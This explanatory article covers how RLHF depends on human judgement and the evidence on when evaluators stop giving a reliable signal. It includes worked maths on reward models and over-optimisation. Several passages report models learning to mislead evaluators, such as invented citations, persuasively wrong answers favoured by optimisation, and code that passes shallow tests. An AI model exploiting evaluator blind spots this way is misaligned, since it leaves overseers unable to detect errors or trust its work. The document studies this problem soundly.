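# When Human Evaluation Stops Providing a Reliable Training Signal for RLHF: Forecasts and Evidence

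## How RLHF uses human judgement, and what its breakdown would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful or an explanation clear. Researchers first applied it to control problems such as video games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) now counts it as one part of "post-training", the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The other parts are training the model to imitate example answers and reinforcement learning against automatic checks, such as known answers to maths problems.

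RLHF depends on people being able to tell better outputs from worse ones. Many researchers expect that people will no longer be able to do this as models take on harder tasks. What such a breakdown would mean depends on how RLHF uses human judgements.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A tenant whose former landlord has kept the deposit might ask a chatbot for a letter demanding it back. Training starts from a model that can already answer such a request passably. The developer samples several letters from it and shows them to an evaluator, the person who judges outputs for training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about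 73% of the time. They had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted.

Next the developer fits a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects those numbers to people's choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of letter $y$ for request $x$, the probability that the evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

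$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of

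$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the letter the evaluator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. A reward model that puts the chosen letter one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31; one that puts it a point behind incurs 1.31. The evaluator's choice enters this formula, and whether the choice was right does not.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the model in training, so that it writes high-scoring letters more often. If developers maximised the score alone, the policy could drift towards letters on which the reward model is simply mistaken. For that reason, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, RLHF typically includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the one that training started from:

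$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text.

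Even with the penalty, optimisation can make a policy follow a mild preference almost every time. At the exact optimum of this objective, the odds of one letter over another equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. Suppose evaluators prefer the first letter 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A starting model that wrote both letters equally often becomes a policy that writes the first about 58 times as often as the second. Real training may stop short of the optimum, but it shifts the policy in the same direction, with little human oversight. The InstructGPT team ran this last stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, though a developer can collect comparisons on the new policy's outputs and repeat the cycle.

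### True quality, the rating and the predicted rating

The tenant's letter has a true quality, which is the rating an ideal judge with unlimited time and knowledge would give it. It also has a rating from an evaluator who may have five minutes, and a predicted rating from the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write these as $R^*$, $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^{\text{train}}$. RLHF optimises the policy only against $R^{\text{train}}$.

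When an evaluator cannot see a flaw in an answer, the rating no longer matches the answer's true quality. If the letter gives the landlord 30 days to pay and the local law allows 60, an evaluator who doesn't know the law will approve it, and may even prefer it because a firm deadline sounds competent. Wen and colleagues note that people short of time take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

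The predicted rating differs from the actual rating for a different reason. The reward model has seen a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate. It might learn that letters with numbered demands tend to win, then give the highest score to a letter with forty of them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) documents this effect. The researchers trained policies against one reward model with increasing amounts of optimisation, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. As optimisation increased, people's ratings rose and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

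That was a failure of RLHF but not of human judgement, since the people in the study could see that the summaries had got worse. New comparisons can fix that kind of failure. The pipeline has no comparable fix when the evaluator is wrong, because mistaken judgements look the same in the data as correct ones. Forecasts that human evaluation will fail are mostly about this gap between $R^*$ and $R^{\text{human}}$.

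The distance from $R^*$ to $R^{\text{train}}$ combines both faults, and a good reward model does not remove it. For a programming task, Wen and colleagues lacked the data to fit a reward model, so they built a stand-in for $R^{\text{train}}$ that imitated their evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The stand-in approved any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Its correlation with the human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different humans' verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49. A policy trained on such a stand-in therefore learns from a fairly accurate copy of the evaluators' judgement, including their mistakes.

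### Leike's diagram

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a February 2023 talk, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, used a much-repeated graph to show how the human part of the gap could grow (Leike, 2023). The graph plots AI progress against task difficulty. One line shows AI systems becoming able to do harder tasks as AI progresses. The other shows the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate, which does not rise with AI progress. Leike expected RLHF to "start failing" around the point where the lines cross. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that summer, he explained that "humans don't scale with AI progress", though he thought people could still mostly tell which of two ChatGPT responses was better.

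The human line is a bit less rigid than it looks in the drawing. A developer can extend reliable evaluation to harder letters by hiring a tenancy lawyer instead of a crowd worker, or by allowing an hour instead of five minutes. This costs money, and it is limited by what the best available experts can judge. The bigger simplification is the single axis of difficulty, because a task that is hard to do need not be hard to check.

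### Why checking is often easier than producing

Leike based much of his optimism on that difference. In his December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators who could never play at a professional level can see who is winning, and shoppers who could not build a smartphone can choose between two. In computer science, most researchers believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to verify but slow to find (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

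Checking an answer is usually said to be easier than producing one because producing it requires a search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the producer has to find an answer among a vast number of possibilities, whereas the checker has only one candidate to look at. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the difference to recalling a name and picking it from a list. For example, a tenant may be unable to draft a letter but still notice at once that it names the wrong flat.

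The measured evidence that checking work is easier than producing it is weaker than the intuition. Leike points to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, and where separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree and both be wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had AI models check their own solutions to very hard maths problems. With few exceptions, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the result shows that the models check better than that, not that they check well.

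There are also tasks on which the principle fails outright. Leike names signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate, and encrypted images, which are easier to make than to identify. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to know what they had bought. If a reviewer dare not run a piece of code for fear of what it might do, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) adds questions with many right answers: a writer needs only one of them, while a checker may have to rule on borderline cases. (Not always. There are endless odd numbers and anyone can check one.)

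Deception, deliberate or not, is the exception that matters most for RLHF. Leike concedes that inputs built to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. In the forum thread *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter on one of his proposals goes further, arguing that selecting work that looks promising to a reviewer also selects work that fools the reviewer, so evaluation loses its advantage. This is hard to dismiss as a special case like cryptography, because RLHF roughly does select what looks good to a reviewer. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

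Leike's principle is consistent with his diagram. Where checking work is easier than doing it, evaluators can guide a model well past their own level at the task, but only up to a limit. Where checking is harder, the model could reach that limit before it is even as good as a competent person.

### The breakdown point

The *breakdown point* for a given kind of task is the capability level beyond which more training on human judgements no longer improves true quality. It depends on the judge and the conditions. The same model could be past this point when a crowd worker has five minutes to judge its work, but not when a lawyer has an afternoon. A model can pass the breakdown point because most of its abilities come from sources other than RLHF. Lambert credits RLHF with a comparatively small gain in capabilities, and training against automatic checks would continue after a breakdown. A breakdown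 would therefore not halt AI progress. Models could keep improving at tasks that can be scored automatically, but people would lose their means of improving the advice, strategy and research that can't be scored that way.

"RLHF has stopped working" can mean at least three things. The evaluator may do no better than chance, picking the better of two responses half the time. The evaluator may favour worse responses for some recurring reason that a policy can learn, so that training rewards the mistake. Or the evaluator's judgements may be sound but teach the model nothing new, because it already does everything the evaluator would recognise as an improvement.

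These need not happen together, even for one letter. Suppose the same evaluator, with five minutes and no legal training, compares a model's letters as the model improves. At first the letters are clumsy and sometimes rude, and every comparison helps. Later they are all polite and clear, so the evaluator's judgements of tone are still correct but no longer help the model improve.

A somewhat stronger model starts to cite tenancy law and invents some of the citations. Suppose evaluators prefer a letter with an invented citation to an honest letter without one in 60% of comparisons. By the arithmetic above, full optimisation makes the letter with the invented citation 58 times as common as the honest one. A much stronger model doesn't need to invent anything. Its letters differ in tactics, such as whether to mention the tenant's dated photographs of the flat now or save them for court, and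 the evaluator is guessing which is better. In this example, RLHF first stops improving the tone, then makes the legal content worse, and finally provides no useful signal on tactics. The order could be different for another task.

A developer could easily miss the damage. When evaluators guess, their agreement with one another falls towards a coin-flip, and somebody should notice. When they share a liking for impressive citations, agreement holds up and the reward climbs. Leike made a related point to 80,000 Hours: RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes that people would find, and from the evaluator's chair that looks the same as avoiding mistakes. (How much error of either kind training can bear is a separate matter.)

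This is why it makes sense to ask about breakdown task by task. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) prefers to think about supervising AI on hard tasks rather than supervising an agent smarter than its supervisors, though he regards the two as in some sense equivalent. The question about tasks is easier to answer because it can be tested. It is hard to tell whether a model is smarter than a tenancy lawyer, but one can test whether the lawyer, given an hour, picks the better of two letters. Difficulty varies even within a profession. The speaker in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* says that some parts of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, seem easier to evaluate than others.

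Human evaluation may never break down on some tasks. People can see that a chess engine won without understanding its strategy. Human judgement may also stay reliable, at least in part, on matters of taste. If readers prefer a warmer letter, their preference is most of what quality means in that case, so $R^*$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ can't differ much.

"When" is ambiguous as well. It can mean a capability level, such as the point at which models draft entire court filings, or a date. Converting the level to a date requires forecasting AI progress and guessing how much developers will spend on better evaluators. Two people could therefore agree exactly on what crowd workers can judge and still differ by a decade on when RLHF fails. Leike's diagram marks a level on axes without units and gives no date.

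## What human evaluators miss

Putting numbers on the human line in Leike's diagram means measuring how often people misjudge a model's work. The cleanest cases are outputs that nobody trained to please the judges in question, because training on approval can itself raise the error rate. (Most chatbots have had some RLHF, so few recent outputs are completely clean in this sense.)

Many studies measure agreement between evaluators instead of error, since agreement needs no answer key. The two are only loosely related. Suppose two evaluators each pick the better of two responses with probability $p$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

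$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If each comparison has a right answer and evaluators err independently, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors implies that each is right 84% of the time. That estimate is too low if some disagreements reflected different preferences rather than mistakes, and too high if the contractors shared a blind spot and agreed on wrong answers. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, notes that even unanimous annotators may all be mistaken. A study that independently checks which answers are right is therefore as useful as several that report only agreement.

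### Facts and summaries

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers to look for errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by AI models. The workers were native English speakers with perfect approval records on earlier jobs. They earned 60p per pair of responses and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to check both responses for several kinds of error, and they were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate which errors were really there.

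The models also received hidden instructions to sound either cautious or assertive. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error.

| Tone requested | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers | Misstates the request: crowdworkers | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
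| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

If the researchers' error rates are correct, the crowdworkers missed about four in five factual errors in ordinary responses and about nine in ten in confident-sounding ones. These figures are minimums, because some of the errors the crowdworkers flagged may not have been real.

The researchers' figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased, and the 300 responses are spread over five writing styles, or about 60 per style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three responses. The crowdworkers labelled a much larger set, though. They flagged three times as many errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones, even though the cautious responses were shorter and had fewer real errors.

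The columns on misstating the request are in some ways more worrying. Anyone who reads both an article and its summary can catch a summary that gets the article wrong, even without knowing the subject. Yet the crowdworkers flagged only about a third as many of these errors as the researchers did. The workers were paying attention. In an earlier round, when the researchers slipped in responses to a completely different request, workers marked them down more than 97% of the time.

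An error matters in RLHF to the extent that it lowers the overall rating. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group of people to rate the responses from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria those raters thought important. A factual error lowered the rating much less than a refusal did. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall rating, although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

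### Scientific questions

More time helps little when the evaluator doesn't know the field. Domain experts wrote GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right. Guessing among the four options would get 25% on average. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they identified in retrospect.

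If people either know an answer or guess, a score of 34% means they know about 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% means they know about 53%. So on these questions, expertise helped far more than half an hour of searching, but people with the right training still got about a third wrong.

GPQA tested people's ability to answer questions, whereas an evaluator judges a model's answer, which comes with an explanation that could help or mislead. But choosing among four candidates is already close to evaluation, and someone who can't pick out the right answer is in a poor position to grade one. (The popular "Diamond" version of GPQA is no use for this comparison. It keeps only the questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, so a large gap between them is built in.)

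### Code

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with correctness (0.49). If two verdicts had only correctness in common, they would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something else that both people reacted to.

The likely cause is their shared reliance on simple tests, which a program can pass while failing on unusual inputs. This is weak evidence of how professional reviewers would do on code from current models. Those reviewers would presumably write harder tests, but they would still have to think of an input on which the program fails.

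### Mathematical proofs

Proofs can show the limits of specialist evaluators because their correctness doesn't depend on taste. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five small problems from their own specialty, a branch of optimisation. They expected a strong student to be able to solve each within a day. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for the three easier problems and false ones for the other two. The false proofs "initially appeared plausible and even convincing" to Feldman and Karbasi, who found the deep flaws only after examining them in detail.

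Both specialists found the flaws, so this was a near miss, and five problems are too few to estimate an error rate. But the case does show that a specialist's first impression is not enough, and an evaluator with a quota might have stopped there. The specialists could also have made the opposite error. On the second problem, GPT-5 derived a different bound from the one they had conjectured, and when they checked it, GPT-5 was right and their conjecture was false. A hurried evaluator who graded against the expected answer would have marked a correct proof wrong.

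Careful checking is slow. For *Hard2Verify*, 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, checked each step of 200 proofs by leading 2025 models. They had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and AI models. Even so, an average proof took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The models usually began correctly and went wrong after a few steps, so an evaluator who reads the opening closely and skims the rest would miss the errors.

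*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) is a large collection of model-written proofs that human judges marked correct or incorrect. The judges could flag a verdict as uncertain but did so for under 3% of proofs. They may have been right to be so confident, but Feldman and Karbasi would also have felt fairly confident before their detailed check.

Experts catch many flaws in proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compared human and AI grading of university-level proofs, the human experts consistently penalized circular reasoning and unstated assumptions, while AI judges tended to give generous credit even when they identified a fatal flaw. There is also some evidence that experts may miss things. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) built an automatic grader whose average marks closely tracked those of human experts, and reports that the grader showed potential for spotting nuances the experts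 might overlook, though it also missed some high-level logical errors.

Formal verification still requires some human checking. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had copies of GPT-5 write and check proofs, then ran the results through Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs automatically. A person only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the original problem. But the paper carries a notice that nobody should take any of its proofs as correct yet, because human experts are still sorting the right ones from the wrong ones.

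### Professional work

Most of what people want from AI models at work has no answer key, so studies of professional work measure agreement between graders instead. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation without being told who or what had produced them. The tasks covered 44 occupations and took a professional about seven hours on average to complete. Each comparison took the graders over an hour, compared with three minutes for the crowdworkers.

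Agreement between GDPval's graders was 70.8%, slightly below the figure for InstructGPT's contractors, though the two measures are not quite the same. GDPval's graders could declare a tie, and a tie against a win counted as half an agreement. Under that scoring, two people choosing at random among "model", "human" and "tie" would average 56% agreement. The professional graders clearly did better than that, but not by a wide margin.

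Agreement was also highest for the less capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders could tell those models' work from a professional's more easily and seldom preferred it. Agreement therefore drops as models approach professional standard. This would be expected if evaluators were nearing their limit, but it would also be expected of perfectly good evaluators, because there is less to agree on when two pieces of work are about equally good.

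*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business decisions, gave graders even more to read. Forty-seven specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote its 413 tasks, based on cases from their own careers. Two specialists independently graded six leading models' responses to each task, which took around five hours per task, or 50 minutes per response. They ranked the responses by preference, scored them on general qualities such as reasoning, and checked them against a list of requirements that the task's author had written.

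Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.34 for the preference rankings. Ignoring ties, two graders with that score put $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs, or 67%, in the same order. So the crude agreement rate has been around 70% across contractors comparing chatbot answers, professionals spending an hour on a comparison, and specialists spending an afternoon on six responses. The tasks became harder as the graders became better, which may be why the rate barely changed.

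On this kind of task, at least, specialists in 2026 could still tell that the best professional work was better than the models'. On 33 tasks, Arnal and colleagues added an answer by the task's own author, and graders ranked it above every model's response 74% of the time. These answers also met 95% of the requirements, but each task's requirements and answer were written by the same person.

### Different tastes or missed errors?

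Perhaps the professionals noticed everything but valued different things. A blunt restructuring plan might please one executive and alarm another without either being mistaken. If different values explain most of the low agreement, it is not evidence that human evaluation is failing.

EuroExec allows a partial test of whether taste explains why graders disagree, because the same graders gave both subjective scores and checklist scores. If it does, they should agree more when they only judge whether a response meets a stated requirement, and they did. Two graders' general scores for a response correlated at 0.29, and their checklist scores at 0.52. When graders disagreed on a checklist item, "yes" against "no" was the least common combination, and many disagreements involved a verdict of "partial".

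Graders differ in strictness even in mathematics. In *GTBench* (2026), experts graded model-written proofs in graph theory, and their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the disagreement partly to different views of what deserves partial credit, so two mathematicians can see the same gap in a proof and deduct different marks.

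In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants who graded the same student proofs agreed on their quality 87% of the time. When they disagreed, it was often because one of them had overlooked an error. A model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a student's.

The objection therefore explains part of the disagreement, possibly most of it in business tasks, but it doesn't explain the errors on which evaluators agree. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed well on factual errors by the researchers' measure, largely because nearly everyone answered "no error". Wen and colleagues' evaluators also shared blind spots.

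In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people recognise a bus in a photograph even though nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like. They worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agreement rates can't identify those tasks. Planting known errors in professional work and counting how many the graders catch would be a much better test.

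### What money and better evaluators can fix

The measured errors have four main causes: too little time, too little knowledge, a bias towards style, and real disagreement about what is good. These causes overlap (a rushed evaluator relies more on style), but spending more reduces some of them more than others.

Lack of time is the easiest cause of missed errors to fix. The crowdworkers who missed most misstatements of the source had all the information they needed, and lacked only a few more minutes and a reason to spend them checking. The obstacle is the cost of paying evaluators for that time. At an hour per comparison, 10,000 comparisons would occupy about five people for a year, and the work that needs checking keeps getting longer.

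Developers can also pay for expertise, up to a point. On GPQA, people trained in the field scored nearly twice as high as clever outsiders, but they still got about a third of the answers wrong. Checking proofs can require more than general training in the subject. Feldman and Karbasi could find the flaws in GPT-5's proofs because the problems came from their own research, and for many questions at that level only a handful of people in the world are as well placed. A developer might persuade them to check a few proofs, but is unlikely to persuade them to label training data all year.

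It is less clear how much style influences better evaluators. Checking every claim should protect against an assertive tone, and simple changes to the procedure may help too. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had first looked for specific errors gave overall ratings that more closely reflected the errors they had noticed. Professionals who have an hour for the task still respond to presentation. In GDPval, they rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 highest, and it stood out for qualities such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. When the researchers gave GPT-5 instructions to check its work thoroughly, most of which concerned layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

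Graders' preference for good layout is only partly bias. A client who pays for a slide deck wants it to look good, so layout is part of its true quality. But a grader can see that a layout is tidy at a glance and may need twenty minutes to find a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

Developers can't eliminate real disagreement about what is good by paying more. This disagreement does less harm than its size suggests, because averaging over many graders yields stable results. In EuroExec, the ten harshest and the ten most lenient graders ranked the models almost identically. But neither averaging nor better evaluation can settle whose preferences a model should follow when executives, or their employees, want different things, so the developer has to choose.

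Evaluators can also miss errors because nobody yet has the knowledge to recognize them, which no budget can fix. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence. A panel of the best of them, with unlimited time and no weakness for confident prose, would probably have approved a paper that assumed it. They changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. An evaluator who has to rate a model's research proposal within hours can't wait for advances like these.

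## How much evaluator error training can bear

An evaluator's error rate alone isn't enough to predict when training will break down. It also matters how the errors are distributed between good and bad outputs, and whether the policy can learn to produce the outputs that evaluators misjudge. If 90% of the outputs are correct, an evaluator who approves everything is right 90% of the time but teaches the policy nothing. Yet an evaluator who is right only 65% of the time can train a good policy if the mistakes are random and there are enough labels.

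### The useful signal

Suppose the evaluator approves or rejects each output, and an approval earns a reward of 1. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong ones. A correct output then earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so being correct is worth

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one who approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one who favours wrong answers.

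An evaluator who makes random mistakes at rate $e$ approves $1-e$ of the correct outputs and $e$ of the wrong ones, so $J = 1 - 2e$. At a 30% error rate, seven of every ten labels push the policy the right way and three push it the wrong way, which leaves 0.4 of the signal. The signal grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so matching the signal-to-noise ratio of perfect labels takes about $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ times as many labels.

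The same arithmetic works for comparisons. An evaluator who picks the better of two responses with probability $p$ supplies a signal of $2p-1$. The earlier formula for the agreement rate $A$ between two evaluators with unrelated mistakes gives $(2p-1)^2 = 2A-1$. If the mistakes really are random, then at the usual agreement of around 70% a developer would need only 2.5 times as many labels, which is affordable.

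Evaluators can also be fairly accurate and still give a weak signal. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed about four in five factual errors in ordinary responses. If every error they flagged was real, they were still 84% accurate, but their signal was only 0.21.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how $J$ affects a common training method in which the developer samples several answers to one problem and reinforces the above-average ones. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the share of wrong answers doesn't change systematically, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. In this model, as long as $J$ stays positive, noise slows learning without changing where the policy ends up. A $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. (This is less than the fourfold increase in labels that the square rule gives, because their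 calculation averages away the scatter.) When they added artificial noise to the checks on Python problems, training switched from improving the policy to making it worse as $J$ crossed zero.

Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift as the policy changes. If they do, $J$ gives only the current direction of learning. The drift can be large when errors are systematic.

### A worked case of systematic error

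The following numbers are invented for illustration. A starting model produces three kinds of output:

| Kind of output | Starting share | Evaluator approves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 80% of the time |
| Plainly wrong | 45% | 20% of the time |
| Persuasively wrong | 5% | 90% of the time |

This evaluator is 76.5% accurate, with a signal of 0.53. Suppose the reward is the approval rate $a(y)$ of an output $y$. The RLHF objective then has the exact optimum

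$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{a(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from it, in units of approval. At $\beta = 0.05$, if one output has five percentage points more approval than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by $e$, or about 2.7. A lower $\beta$ increases this factor, so it means heavier optimisation.

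| | Starting model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 82.7% | 57.5% | 6.3% |
| Plainly wrong | 45% | 3.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Persuasively wrong | 5% | 13.6% | 42.5% | 93.7% |
| Approval rate | 53.5% | 79.1% | 84.2% | 89.4% |
| Evaluator's accuracy | 76.5% | 70.5% | 50.3% | 14.4% |
| Signal *J* | 0.53 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Mild optimisation works well because it mostly removes plainly wrong outputs. Once those are gone, further optimisation favours persuasively wrong outputs over correct ones, because the evaluator slightly prefers them. Accuracy falls to about 14%, even though the evaluator still approves each kind of output as often as before. The overall approval rate rises steadily throughout.

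As $1/\beta$ rises, the share of correct outputs, $c$, changes at the rate $c(1-c)J$, so it peaks where the signal $J$ reaches zero. Here that happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.18, with 83% of outputs correct. Any optimisation beyond that point makes the policy worse.

A less accurate evaluator can train a better policy. Someone who approves 70% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones of every kind is 65% accurate, but their signal stays at 0.3 throughout, and the policy becomes 82% correct at $\beta = 0.2$ and over 99% correct at 0.05. For the evaluator with a blind spot, making persuasively wrong outputs rarer at the start doesn't help much. If they start at 0.5% instead of 5%, with plainly wrong ones making up the difference, they still reach 60% at $\beta = 0.02$.

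The case makes training look better than it is in some ways and worse in others. It assumes that the reward model reproduces the evaluator's approval rates perfectly, which real reward models don't. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, though real training often stops well short of it. The values of $\beta$ depend on measuring reward as an approval rate, so they are not comparable with the settings developers use.

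### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured a similar rise and fall years earlier, with a different cause, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the human with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, kept a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

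They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. (With the invented evaluator above, keeping the output with the highest approval rate gives a correct one 77% of the time at $n = 4$ but only 16% at $n = 36$, because 36 draws usually include something persuasively wrong.)

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score then followed

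$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data separately for each method, and $b$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ above. Roughly, $a$ is the initial benefit of optimisation and $b$ is how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$ and loses the whole gain by $d = a/b$. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000, which is better support than a good fit to data they had already seen.

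Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked higher. More labels also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. This is mild evidence against the idea that stronger policies over-optimise a given reward model sooner. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

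Later tests broadly support the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall shape.

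*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In theory, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score tracked $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although $\log M$ fitted nearly as well in some runs.

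The pattern persisted when a third of the labels were wrong. Most of those errors probably did little damage, because the noise was heaviest on pairs of nearly equal quality. But the formula also suggests why random error does so little harm. Random error of 30% has the same effect as dividing the number of comparisons by six, which, starting from 300,000, lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 7%.

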